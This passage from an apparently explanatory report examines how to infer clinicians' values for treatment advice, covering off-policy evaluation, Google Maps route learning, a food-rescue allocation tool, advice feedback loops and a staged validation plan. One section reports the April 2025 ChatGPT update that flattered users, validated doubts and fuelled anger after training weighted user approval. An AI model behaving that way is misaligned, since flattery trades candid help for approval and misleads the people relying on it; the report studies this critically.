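|---|---|---|
| 95% | about 10,080 | 2.5 |
| 90% | about 3,810 | 6.7 |
| 80% | about 460 | 56 |
| 50% | 0.1 expected | 262,144 |

All other patients have a weight of zero by the last step. In the third row, one unexpected death among the 460 patients counts as 56 deaths. The last row probably has no patients to learn from. The method is therefore most reliable for policies that hardly differ from current practice, and hospitals have the least reason to adopt those.

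The clinicians' probabilities are also estimates, and errors in them multiply too. If the true probability is 0.80 and the developers' model gives 0.75 at every step, the final weight is 3.2 times too large.

Several variants reduce the instability. Weighted importance sampling divides by the average weight, so a few large weights cannot inflate the total, but this adds some bias. Doubly robust methods start from a model that predicts the value of each treatment and use the weights only to correct the model's errors. If the model is good, the corrections are small and the estimate varies less.

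Perera and colleagues used a weighted variant and obtained a value of 20.4 for their best sepsis policy, compared with 9.4 for the clinicians. They reported an effective sample size, which measures how much of the data overlaps with a policy's choices, of 860 for this policy and 37,915 for the clinicians' own decisions. The comparison therefore used the equivalent of about 2 per cent of the data. One of the competing policies had an effective sample size of 80.

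Their headline result, a fall in estimated mortality from 21.4 per cent under the clinicians to 11.9 per cent under the policy, calls for even more caution. They grouped patients by the expected return of their treatment and calculated the death rate in each group, so the 11.9 per cent is not the death rate of any patients treated by the policy. Their margin of error, 0.01 percentage points, cannot include all the uncertainty in an estimate based on so little overlap.

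None of these variants corrects for information missing from the state. In the crackles example, suppose the developers evaluate a policy of giving everyone the drug. Importance weighting estimates the gain from the patients who received it, 85 per cent of whom had clear lungs. If patients who wait do equally well with and without crackles, the estimated gain is 3.1 per patient, twice what the clinician achieves. The true gain is 0.4, less than a third of what she achieves. The missing sign that makes the drug look better than it is in this analysis of outcomes also makes the clinician look averse to it when developers study her choices. Perera and colleagues say their method reduces bias from factors the data do not fully capture, but no part of it could identify a sign like this one.

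Tan and colleagues did not use off-policy evaluation, arguing that the values would not be comparable because each policy had a different reward. They could have evaluated all the policies on one common outcome, such as survival. Their regressions avoid the exploding weights but depend just as much on the recorded variables being sufficient.

### Agreement with clinicians

Perera and colleagues found that mortality was usually lowest when clinicians' doses were close to the recommended ones and higher when they differed in either direction. They take this V shape as a sign of a good policy, but it could also arise if the policy had no benefit. If the recommended doses are typical for the recorded state, the patients who received very different doses will include many whose doctors saw a reason for concern that wasn't recorded, and those patients die more often whatever the dose.

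Measuring simple agreement with clinicians' decisions avoids this problem, but it can show only that a program has learned current practice. That is useful for prediction and may help to expose gross errors. Behaviour cloning could also learn current practice, without a reward function, and the 2019 ventilator study did not compare IRL with it. Agreement may not be highest with the best clinicians. Yu and colleagues' policy matched 44.5 per cent of sedation decisions for patients who came off the ventilator at the first attempt, whose care the study treated as expert, and 63.4 per cent for patients who needed the ventilator again. But the study judged expertise by outcomes, so the second group may have been sicker and their treatment easier to predict.

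Falling override rates are similarly ambiguous. Singh and colleagues would treat low rates among both skilled and unskilled clinicians as evidence that the system has nearly solved the problem. But they also describe a clinician who accepts 95 per cent of recommendations without much thought, which would also lower the rate.

A more demanding check would use a change in conditions, such as a new drug or an old one losing effectiveness. Developers could fit a reward to records from before the change, use it to predict clinicians' decisions afterwards, and compare those predictions with a cloned policy's. If the reward gave better predictions, that would be evidence that it had captured some of the clinicians' aims. None of these studies made that comparison, and even if one had succeeded, only a prospective trial could show whether patients would do better with the advice.

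## Evidence from systems in use

### Routes in Google Maps

Google has used IRL to infer which routes people prefer and to suggest routes in Google Maps. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) describes the method. Barnes and colleagues used 110 million recorded trips as demonstrations, and their largest reward model had 360 million parameters. They believe theirs is the largest published study of IRL in a real-world setting.

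Barnes and colleagues modeled each road segment as a state and each turn as an action. The world's road network has hundreds of millions of segments, so solving the decision problem at every update takes a great deal of computation. They reduced this work in four ways.

1. They divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward model for each, in parallel. The models did worse outside their own regions, which suggests that preferences differ from place to place.
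2. They simplified the map, for example by merging any segment that has only one exit with the next segment. Training then ran 2.7 times as fast, with almost no loss of accuracy.
3. They started each calculation from the reward of the best route to the destination, which a standard route-finding algorithm can compute cheaply. This made maximum-entropy IRL 16 per cent faster.
4. They assumed that a driver weighs up all the possible routes for the next few segments and then follows the single best route. They call this Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP).

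With an unlimited horizon in the fourth step, RHIP becomes maximum-entropy IRL, and with a horizon of one step it uses the same choice model as Bayesian IRL, another older method. With a horizon of ten steps, RHIP produced the most accurate routes and trained 70 per cent faster than maximum-entropy IRL. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people, too, plan the next stretch carefully and approximate the rest. Their accuracy figures are weak evidence for this, because RHIP beat the next-best IRL method by only 0.2 percentage points. They call the difference statistically significant, but the p-values were 0.051 for driving and 0.122 for two-wheelers.

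A learned reward also takes less computation to use than a learned policy. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) describes a system that computes the reward of every road segment once and stores the results. A fast search then finds the best route between any two places. A policy would have to learn separately how to reach each destination.

### What the 16 to 24 per cent measures

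The reported improvement of 16 to 24 per cent in route quality comes from held-out trips, not a live test. Barnes and colleagues fitted the reward to trips from some dates in a two-week period and tested it on trips from other dates. They counted a route as correct only if it matched the driver's route exactly. They compared the results with a baseline that chose the fastest route after applying hand-set penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads.

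Worldwide, the share of car trips where the suggested route exactly matched the actual one rose from 42.8 to 49.6 per cent, a relative gain of about 16 per cent. The 24 per cent figure is for two-wheelers such as scooters, whose published match rates cover only nine metropolitan areas. Rawat and Rust cite the 16 to 24 per cent range as an improvement in global route quality without mentioning that it refers to match rates. An exact match is a strict test, since the average car trip crosses about 100 road segments and one different turn counts as a failure. The average overlap between the suggested and actual routes rose much less, from 69.1 to 72.1 per cent.

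The learned reward therefore predicts drivers' choices better than the hand-set rule. The match rate doesn't measure whether people who received the new routes arrived sooner or liked them more. Google would have to test that by giving some users the new routes and others the old ones. Barnes writes that the model produced "intuitive wins" in live experiments of this kind, but gives no figures.

The results also raise doubts about whether the model learned preferences. The table shows the figures for driving in the nine metropolitan areas. All the learned rewards use RHIP.

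| Basis for choosing the route | Exact matches | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% | 65.7% |
| Fastest route with hand-set penalties | 42.7% | 68.2% |
| Learned weights on road features | 45.5% | 69.7% |
| Neural network using road features | 46.3% | 69.6% |
| A separate number for each road segment | 49.3% | 71.0% |
| Neural network plus a number for each segment | 50.3% | 70.9% |

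The separate numbers alone could provide most of the gain, and they make up nearly all of the 360 million parameters. Such a number may reflect something drivers like or dislike about a road, or it may correct an error in the map. In Nottingham, Google's data marked a road as private because it had a gate, and Maps sent drivers on a long detour. The gate is almost never closed, and people regularly drove through, so the model learned to raise that segment's reward. In Spokane, it learned a large penalty for a segment that the map wrongly showed as drivable. Barnes and colleagues found these examples among the largest numbers, so map errors may be less common among the rest.

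Correcting the map helps drivers, whatever the cause of the error. But a number fitted to one road doesn't apply to a road that opens next year, whereas a weight on surface quality would. A hospital could also improve its predictions by fitting a separate number to each drug at each clinic, but some of those numbers would reflect what the pharmacy had in stock rather than preferences.

### Allocating donated food

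Volunteers for 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Staff called dispatchers decide which organisation receives each donation. In the late 2010s, 20 per cent of the recipient organisations were getting 70 per cent of the donations. The charity had not planned this, but dispatchers tended to remember the organisations they had used recently. A reward inferred from their past decisions would probably have favoured those organisations too.

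Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, instead asked people to compare possible recipients. They worked for a year with 23 participants: three staff members, six volunteers, six people from donor organisations and eight from recipient organisations. Fifteen completed all the individual sessions. The people who eat the food did not take part, because the charity had no contact details for them and Lee and colleagues expected them to know little about how the charity works.

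Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should receive a donation. Each question described the options using eight factors, including travel time, the local poverty rate and the number of weeks since the last donation. The researchers fitted a weighted sum of these factors to each person's answers, using a choice model much like Bradley-Terry but with normally distributed noise. Participants could also write their own scoring rule, and many then answered more questions to update the fitted model.

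The fitted models predicted an average of 83 per cent of participants' answers to 50 new questions, with a range of 56 to 94 per cent, and the written rules predicted 78 per cent. Ten of the 15 people who saw both models chose the fitted one as the better account of their beliefs. One man chose his written rule, although it predicted 76 per cent of his answers and the fitted model predicted 90 per cent. He thought policy should follow from principles rather than judgements about individual cases.

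How people were asked also affected the values they expressed. Lee and colleagues describe a staff member whose comparisons emphasised travel time because the questions reminded her of daily operations. Her written rule put more weight on poverty and income. She chose the model fitted to her comparisons because she found it more realistic, but fitting either source more accurately could not have settled which one to use.

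The tool combined the models by having each one rank all the eligible organisations and adding up the rankings with the Borda count. The researchers chose this rule deliberately and explained it to the participants, which does not happen when a reward is fitted to pooled answers. The participants also proposed how to divide the votes, on average giving 46 per cent to staff, 24 per cent to recipient organisations, 19 per cent to volunteers and 11 per cent to donors. Because there were so few staff members, each had about five times as many votes as a representative of a recipient organisation.

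Participants tried the tool on a researcher's laptop, and Lee and colleagues tested it on 1,760 past donations. They measured how evenly donations were distributed using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every organisation receives the same number and 100 when one receives them all. It was 42 for the tool and 68 for the dispatchers. Choosing at random gave 32, so an even distribution alone does not show that the tool had learned anyone's values. The poverty figures are better evidence. The median poverty rate in the areas served was 21.6 per cent under the tool and 18.3 per cent under the dispatchers. The median journey was also slightly shorter under the tool.

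This was a simulation whose only constraints were opening hours and the types of food each organisation accepts, whereas a dispatcher also has to find someone who answers the phone and wants the food. The voting tool doesn't appear to have been put into use in this form. Carnegie Mellon University's *Using Technology to Help People Facing Food Insecurity*, which mentions an award from 2020, still describes the use of AI at the charity as a long-term aim.

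In 2024 Food Rescue Hero, the software platform that the dispatchers use, added a simpler tool called Suggested Nonprofits. According to Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution*, it grew out of research with Lee. The tool removes organisations that are closed or can't take the food. It ranks the others higher if they are nearby or have not had a donation for a while, and a dispatcher still makes the decision. The description does not mention models of individual stakeholders or voting. The tool also leaves out local food insecurity because the data do not cover every area the platform serves, although the participants in 2019 had all favoured places with poorer access to food.

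In the post *People Over Algorithms*, Ridge, a member of Food Rescue Hero's staff, claims that the quarter of sites with the fewest donations have doubled their number of donations since the launch. The post gives no comparison group, and sites chosen for unusually low numbers tend to rise afterwards anyway. A site can also double its number by going from one donation to two.

*A Deployment Study of a Data-Driven Volunteer Engagement System for Food Security*, which involved the same charity, reports that better-timed notifications to volunteers made food rescues more efficient. The live system predicts which volunteers will respond, but it does not infer anyone's view of who should get the food.

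### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI trained the update in the usual way, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning with several reward signals. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

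The new version was too agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI believes the update's combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept this behaviour in check. User ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. This early assessment covers several changes made at once, so it does not establish how much of the effect came from the ratings.

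Before release, the update generally did well in tests on fixed sets of questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt "slightly off", but none explicitly identified sycophancy, and OpenAI's launch checks did not test for it. The company gave more weight to the positive results and completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

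The user trial was a poor check on the new reward signal because it measured much the same thing. Its results included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and users' preferences between answers. If training makes a model better at winning approval, its results in such a trial will improve whether or not its advice is good.

A small shift in the weight given to user ratings can change which answer training favours. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user ratings put the flattering answer 3 points ahead. If the ratings have 20 per cent of the total weight, the candid answer leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. At 30 per cent, the flattering answer leads by 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2.

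Overoptimisation usually exploits errors in the learned reward. Here, though, the ratings may have recorded users' approval accurately, so collecting more of them would not have revealed the problem. A person who is angry with a colleague may like an answer that takes his side, then regret the message it led him to send. A clinician might approve of a recommendation that agrees with her first diagnosis, months before anyone can tell whether the recommendation helped the patient.

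OpenAI said that it would add tests for sycophancy, treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, and give more weight to expert testers even when user trials look good. It also planned to let some users try certain updates early and comment on them. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should catch advice that people come to regret, though someone can stay satisfied with bad advice if they never learn how it harmed them.

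### How advice changes the decisions a system learns from

Once a system gives advice, later decisions partly reflect that advice. Google recorded the trips in its study while people were navigating with Maps, so many drivers were probably following its directions. A driver who follows them because she doesn't know the area will appear to prefer that route. The test trips have the same problem, so a model can score well by matching the directions people were given. Like clinicians' overrides, the trips through the Nottingham gate are better evidence of preferences, because people made them even though Maps had been sending drivers another way.

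A hospital's system would face the same difficulty, and there is little experience to guide it. None of the three systems above combines a professional's decisions with her judgements to advise her. Singh and colleagues come closest with their proposal for learning from overrides, but they report no outcomes.

Suppose a clinician would treat 47 per cent of a group of patients without advice. Because of a sampling error, the developers conclude that she slightly prefers to treat, and the system recommends treatment for the whole group. She accepts half of the recommendations without much thought and decides the other cases as before. The new records show her treating 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.47 = 73.5 per cent of the patients. If the developers refit a softmax with β = 1 to these records without accounting for the system's advice, they will infer that she values treating 1.02 more than not treating,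 whereas her unaided choices imply that she values it 0.12 less.

The original error now looks like a strong preference, and further records will only make the developers more confident in it. The system would keep recommending treatment even if she accepted 6 per cent of its advice automatically, because she would still treat slightly more than half of the patients. If she would have treated only 30 per cent on her own, she would have to accept about 29 per cent of the advice automatically for the error to persist. The error therefore persists most easily in close decisions, which are also the ones where a clinician is most likely to want advice.

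Developers can reduce the problem by recording what the system recommended and whether the clinician saw it before she decided. They could then model her unaided decisions separately. But if the system advises her on every case, they will soon have no recent unaided decisions to use.

Ratings have a similar weakness because users can rate only the answers they receive. As a chatbot becomes more agreeable, its new ratings contain less evidence about how people would respond to candid answers.

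Some feedback loops correct themselves. Suggested Nonprofits moves an organisation up the list when it hasn't received food for a while, so each accepted suggestion moves the recipient down the list for the next donation. A tool that learned from dispatchers' choices could instead move the recipient up, by treating each donation as further evidence that dispatchers preferred that organisation.

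## Experiments a decision-support system needs

A hospital can run seven tests on a system that infers a clinician's values, starting with simulations and ending with a randomised trial. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends a similar sequence for systems that help choose heart drugs: testing on old records, running the system silently, holding a trial, and then continuing surveillance. That sequence has no step that checks whether a system has learned anyone's values, so several of the tests below check this.

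| Test | Failures it can catch | Failures it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery of known rewards | Bugs, too little data, sensitivity to a wrong choice model | Any bias the developers did not think to simulate |
| Prediction for new clinicians and sites | Dependence on one hospital's habits or stock | A reward that only copies behaviour |
| Equal time on each kind of data | A source that adds nothing or does harm | An error common to both sources |
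| Changed options or effects | Habits mistaken for aims | Differences between what people say and do |
| Repeated questions and review | Unstable answers, trade-offs the clinician rejects | Poor medical judgement |
| Silent running | Missing or late data, unfamiliar patients | How clinicians respond to advice |
| Randomised trial | Harmful, ignored or useless advice | Rare harms and later changes in practice |

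Published guidelines for clinical studies of AI cover what researchers should report, not how good a result has to be. The hospital therefore has to set its own pass marks, and should do so before it sees any results.

### Recovering known rewards

The developers first simulate clinicians with known reward functions and try to recover those functions from the simulated decisions, a check psychologists call parameter recovery. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, recommend plotting the recovered values against the true ones. A weak correlation or a consistent bias means the code has a bug or the experiment is too small. If the recovered parameters are correlated with each other but the true ones were not, the parameters are trading off against each other in the model.

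The simulated data should resemble the data the hospital will have, including the number of patients and the gaps in their charts. *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters* describes a thorough version of this test for models of choices between outcomes at different times. For each model, the researchers drew 100 sets of parameters from its fits to real participants, taking each set from one person to preserve any relationships between the parameters. They then simulated the original experiment 100 times with each set.

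The rationality coefficient β can be especially hard to recover. Wilson and Collins simulated 1,000 learners who each chose 1,000 times between two slot machines, and recovered β well only when it was between about 1 and 10, because reliable people make few mistakes to measure. If two treatments differ in value by one unit, a clinician with a β of 5 makes about 1.3 mistakes in 200 decisions, and one with a β of 10 makes about 0.01. Roughly a quarter of clinicians with a β of 5 would make no mistakes, so their records would look like those of clinicians with a β of 10.

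Wilson and Collins warn that successful recovery is a best case, because real minds are more complex than the model. The developers should therefore also simulate clinicians who violate the model's assumptions, such as one who considers only the current month, one who judges comparisons by regret, and one who responds to a sign missing from the chart. Where possible, they should fit each simulated clinician with both the standard model and one that includes her bias, then compare the results to see how much error the wrong assumption causes.

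The developers also need to know whether their data can distinguish the right model from the others. They can check by simulating data from each model, fitting all the models to it and counting how often the true one fits best. *Increased generalisation in trait anxiety is driven by aversive value transfer* reports such a check with 120 simulated data sets from each of two models. The true model fitted best in 104 cases for one and 101 for the other. The far-sighted and short-sighted accounts of the clinician who treats in 30 per cent of months predict identical records, so the true one would fit best only about half the time. The developers would then know in advance that they need another kind of data.

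A reasonable pass mark is that the recovered reward leads to the same treatment recommendation as the true reward for at least 95 per cent of simulated patients, both with the drugs' current effects and with altered ones. The hospital could accept a lower figure for clinicians who violate the model, as long as the developers can detect the violation from data a real clinician would also supply.

### Predicting new clinicians and new sites

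If the developers split the records at random, the same clinicians and the same pharmacy appear in both the training and test sets. For a harder test, they can hold out all the decisions of some clinicians, including everyone at one or more hospitals. They can apply a shared reward function to these new clinicians directly. If the system is meant to learn individual values, they should fit it to a fixed number of each new clinician's decisions and predict the rest.

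The comparison is with behaviour cloning, using the same patient information and the same training decisions. Both models predict every held-out decision, so the cases where only one of them is right determine which is better. Suppose the inferred reward alone is right in 10 per cent of cases and the cloned policy alone in 5 per cent. The number of decisions needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the 5 per cent level is

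n = (1.96 √p + 0.84 √(p − d²))² / d²,

where p is the share of cases in which exactly one model is right, here 0.15, and d is the difference in accuracy, here 0.05. This gives about 470 decisions. If the models disagreed about which cases they got right twice as often, with the same 5-point difference, the test would need about 940.

The formula treats the decisions as independent, but decisions by the same clinician tend to favour the same model. The intraclass correlation ρ measures this similarity. With m decisions per clinician, the required number of decisions is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The table assumes a ρ of 0.05, which the developers would have to check in a pilot study.

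| Decisions per clinician | Factor | Total decisions | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.45 | about 680 | 69 |
| 47 | 3.3 | about 1,550 | 33 |
| 100 | 5.95 | about 2,800 | 28 |

The test needs at least 24 clinicians, even with unlimited decisions from each, so recruiting more clinicians is usually better than collecting longer records from a few. Hospitals also differ, and data from 33 clinicians at one hospital provide no evidence about another.

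The inferred reward passes if it predicts better than cloning. If the two tie, the hospital can still keep the inferred reward, since its main advantage should appear when conditions change, but it should check that the inferred reward is not much worse. If the models are equally accurate but differ in 15 per cent of cases, showing that the inferred reward is at most 2 percentage points worse would take about 2,900 decisions before the correction for clustering.

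### Spending the same hours in different ways

The hospital also has to decide whether to ask its clinicians for demonstrations, comparisons or both. The robot study by Bıyık and colleagues had no group that gave only comparisons, and Brown and colleagues' simulations equalised the amount of data rather than the time a person would spend providing it. A fairer experiment would have each clinician spend four hours choosing treatments for written cases and four hours comparing courses of treatment. At four minutes per case and one minute per comparison, each clinician would provide 60 demonstrations and 240 comparisons.

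The developers then fit three rewards for each clinician: one from all her demonstrations, one from all her comparisons, and one from the first half of each. Each reward uses four hours of her time, and each clinician serves as her own control. Half the clinicians should start with the comparisons, to balance the effects of practice and fatigue. If the system chooses its questions based on earlier data, the developers can't reuse the answers this way and would need to assign clinicians at random to the three methods.

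The hospital should test how well all three rewards predict the same new decisions, including some made under changed conditions. Testing them only on comparisons would favour the reward fitted to comparisons. The hospital should use the mixture instead of the best single source only if the mixture predicts better or prevents serious failures for some clinicians. The test can also show when adding a poor source worsens the results from a good one, as the expert's weak play did in Enduro.

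Using past prescriptions takes almost no extra time, so a hospital that has them needs a second version of the experiment. This version should start with those records and test whether four more hours are better spent on comparisons or on written cases.

### Changing the options and their effects

To test transfer, developers describe cases in which something has changed and ask clinicians what they would do. They predict the clinicians' answers by keeping the learned reward fixed and giving the planner the new facts. They again compare these predictions with those of the cloned policy, which has learned what clinicians did before the change.

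In the treat-or-observe example, the true reward predicts that resistance will cut the clinician's use of treatment from 53 to 38 per cent, while a cloned policy without information about the resistance still predicts 53. About 85 independent answers would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting this shift. The developers should choose cases where the models' predictions differ this much, because cases with smaller differences provide little evidence. The recovered reward passes if it predicts the changed decisions better than the cloned policy does, by a margin set in advance.

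Removing a treatment tests the choice model. Suppose a clinician prescribes one diuretic to 40 per cent of similar patients, a nearly identical diuretic to 20 per cent, and a drug of another type to 40 per cent. If the first becomes unavailable, a softmax for this single decision divides its share between the other two in proportion to their existing shares, so it predicts 33 per cent for the second diuretic and 67 per cent for the other drug. A cloned policy adjusted in the same way makes the same prediction. But a clinician who wanted a diuretic would switch to the second one and prescribe it to 60 per cent of patients. Her answers would expose an error in the choice model that neither method can avoid.

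Clinicians have to know about the change, or their answers will reflect their old beliefs. They may also give a textbook answer that they would not follow in a busy clinic. Encouragingly, McVay and colleagues found that medics' answers on a screen predicted some of their behaviour in virtual reality, a more realistic setting. The hospital can also look for real changes in its records, such as a month when a drug was out of stock.

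### Asking again and reviewing the trade-offs

Two weeks later, the developers should repeat some of the questions in a different order and fit the reward again. As Boerstler and colleagues found with kidney allocation, people may change their answers to difficult questions. The hospital needs to know whether these changes affect the advice. The system could pass if the two fitted rewards lead to different recommendations for no more than 5 per cent of patients. If a clinician's trade-offs vary between sessions as much as they differ from her colleagues', there is little reason to build her a personal model.

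The clinician should then review the trade-offs in plain terms, such as "a month of dizziness matters as much as a month and a half of controlled blood pressure", along with cases where they would change her treatment. People may agree with any plausible description of themselves, so the developers should also show her own trade-offs and a colleague's, unlabelled, and ask her to pick hers. If 33 clinicians do this, at least 23 would have to pick correctly for the result to be significant at the 5 per cent level. If fewer do, the model may be wrong, clinicians may not recognise their own priorities, or their priorities may be nearly the same.

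The developers should show a trade-off on its own only when the data determine it. When two rewards fit a user's records equally well but imply opposite priorities, as the true and shaped rewards do, they should show her both, ask which reflects her priorities, and use her answer as new evidence.

Patients should review the trade-offs too, since they live with the side effects. They may reject a weight that accurately reflects their clinician's priorities. The patient and clinician then disagree about values, and a more accurate model of the clinician cannot resolve that disagreement.

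### Silent running

In silent running, the system makes recommendations for current patients, but clinicians don't see them. The antiarrhythmic drug review says that developers should freeze the model beforehand and record how often data are missing, how long the system takes and how often patients differ from those in its training data. In a recent chest X-ray project, described in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, researchers hid the system's output from radiologists, reviewed it afterwards and used the findings to configure the system and prepare its safety documents.

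Silent running has no formal guidelines. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* examined 75 studies published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported technical measures of accuracy, but far fewer checked the output against what was clinically true of the patients. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that the international project CANAIRI is developing guidance. A later review, *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, still describes the practice as variable and unstandardised.

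The main test of a treatment system compares its recommendations with the clinicians' decisions. Independent reviewers should examine the disagreements without knowing which treatment came from the system. They also need information the system didn't have, such as the clinician's notes, or they will miss the same signs it missed, like crackles in the lungs. The system might pass if it works on at least 95 per cent of eligible patients and makes no recommendation that reviewers consider dangerous. But finding no dangerous recommendations among 1,000 patients only shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below about 0.3 per cent.

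Clinicians' decisions during silent running are still free of the system's influence, so the developers should also keep records of them as a baseline for detecting later changes. Silent running cannot show how advice affects those decisions. *High Time for Pathology AI* similarly points out that a system hidden from pathologists cannot be shown to reduce their workload or reporting time.

### A randomised trial

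Before a large trial, a few clinicians should use the system under close supervision. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) sets out DECIDE-AI, a guideline for reporting studies at this stage that covers safety and human factors. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* recommends recording at this stage how clinicians review, override or act on the system's advice, without waiting until the system has proved accurate.

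The trial should compare patients whose clinicians receive the advice with patients whose clinicians don't. Randomising whole clinics or clinicians is usually safer than randomising individual patients, because a clinician who sees the advice for one patient may apply what she learned to the next. In a third group, clinicians should receive advice from a simpler program based on guidelines or behaviour cloning. Without that group, researchers couldn't tell whether a benefit came from inferring clinicians' values or just from reminding clinicians to reconsider.

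The primary outcome should be one that matters to patients, such as strokes or days with serious side effects. Changes in prescriptions are useful secondary outcomes because they help explain the result. The system passes if patients do better by at least an amount chosen in advance and serious harms stay below a set limit. A trial can catch failures that no earlier test could, such as clinicians accepting bad advice or ignoring good advice.

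Such a trial may have to be very large, because most advice does not change treatment. Suppose 20 per cent of patients have a bad outcome without advice. The system disagrees with the clinician about 15 per cent of patients, the clinician follows its advice in half of those cases, and each change of treatment lowers the patient's risk of a bad outcome by 10 percentage points. The overall rate of bad outcomes then falls by only 0.75 percentage points, and a trial would need about 88,000 patients for 80 per cent power, before any allowance for clustering.

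In a more efficient design, the clinician first records her provisional decision. If the system's recommendation differs, a computer randomly decides whether to show it to her. Among the patients for whom it differs, the rate falls by 5 points, so about 1,800 of them are enough, which means enrolling roughly 12,000 patients in all. The provisional decisions also give the developers a continuing supply of unaided choices. But clinicians must know that seeing no advice doesn't mean the system's recommendation matches theirs, and what they learn from earlier advice may still affect their later decisions. The design also doesn't test what happens when clinicians see the advice before forming an opinion, so the larger trial would still be necessary if the hospital plans to use the system that way.

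SPIRIT-AI covers the protocol for an AI trial, and its companion CONSORT-AI covers the report. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) presents CONSORT-AI, which adds 14 items to the general CONSORT checklist. Researchers should state which version of the algorithm they used, how they handled poor data, how the algorithm's output contributed to decisions, and what errors they found. The guideline does not cover systems that keep learning during use. A system that learns from overrides should therefore stay fixed during the trial, so that the result applies to a specific version.

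The general checklists have since changed. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* has 30 items, seven of them new, and a section on open science. The *SPIRIT 2025 statement* added two items and a similar section. The AI extensions were written for the earlier versions, so researchers now have to combine them with the new checklists. *Reporting guidelines for studies involving generative artificial intelligence applications* (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes further guidelines that may apply if the system uses a language model.

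Compliance with the SPIRIT-AI guidelines is uneven. *Concordance with SPIRIT-AI guidelines in reporting of randomized controlled trial protocols* examined 12 protocols for trials in cancer care. All 12 specified the system's output, but only eight stated the algorithm's version and only seven explained what would happen when data were poor or missing.

Han, Acosta and colleagues, in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, found that 70 of 86 trials reported a positive primary result. But many of these trials tested systems for imaging, a different task from recommending treatment. *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes* cites another review, of 39 trials, in which 77 per cent had positive results but only 21 per cent had a low overall risk of bias. The evidence for treatment policies learned from records was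 weaker still in 2020, when Liu, See and colleagues reviewed 21 papers in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*. They describe estimated reductions in mortality, such as from 31 to 24.7 per cent with better control of blood sugar, and conclude that the methods still needed validation in real clinical settings.

### What should count as success

The tests judge a system by whether it agrees with experts, whether experts endorse its advice on reflection, and whether patients do better. These standards can conflict. Agreement is the easiest to measure, but a system scored on it loses marks for being right when the experts are wrong, which is when advice is most useful.

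Researchers sometimes try to fix this by counting agreement only when the patient did well. In *CLR-voyance*, Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026) showed their language model the earlier part of each hospital admission and withheld the later part. Another model used the later part to write questions and marking schemes based on what the care team did next. The researchers excluded patients who were readmitted or died within two years. Their model scored 84.9 per cent, compared with 77.8 per cent for GPT-5.

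Nagar and colleagues describe this score as grounded in outcomes, but it mostly measures agreement with the teams whose patients recovered. A patient can recover despite a poor decision, and the excluded patients include many for whom good advice matters most. They also had four physicians revise marking schemes, grade answers and choose between answers without knowing which model wrote them, which adds a form of endorsement. The system has been in use at a public hospital for more than six months and drafts thousands of notes a day, but these figures don't measure whether patients benefit.

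Endorsement lets a clinician disown a habit. She may see that she has been avoiding a drug because of one bad experience, and prefer advice that ignores it. But her considered opinion can depend on how the developers present the choice, and she can sincerely endorse a treatment that doesn't work. Trust has a similar weakness and is also hard to measure. According to the trade-press article *New reporting guidelines for healthcare AIs released*, the group behind DECIDE-AI left out user trust because clinical AI has no commonly accepted way to measure it.

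*AI as an intervention* argues that developers should start from patient outcomes and work backwards, using silent trials and off-policy evaluation to prepare for randomised trials. Patient outcomes are the right standard for factual questions, such as whether a drug prevents strokes. Advice that leaves patients worse off in every respect is bad even if people agree with it or endorse it.

But measuring outcomes isn't enough to determine what is better when a treatment helps in one way and harms in another. Suppose a trial finds that advice raises the average survival score by 0.05 and the burden score by 0.10. Under the reward used earlier, w × survival − (1 − w) × burden, the advice is an improvement only for someone whose w is above two thirds. It raises the reward by 0.005 when w is 0.7 and lowers it by 0.025 when w is 0.5. The trial doesn't measure w, so someone has to choose it. If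 the researchers infer it from the clinicians' past decisions, the system may succeed by the clinicians' standard and fail by the patients'. The protocol should therefore report both effects separately and state in advance whose weights will be used to judge the advice.
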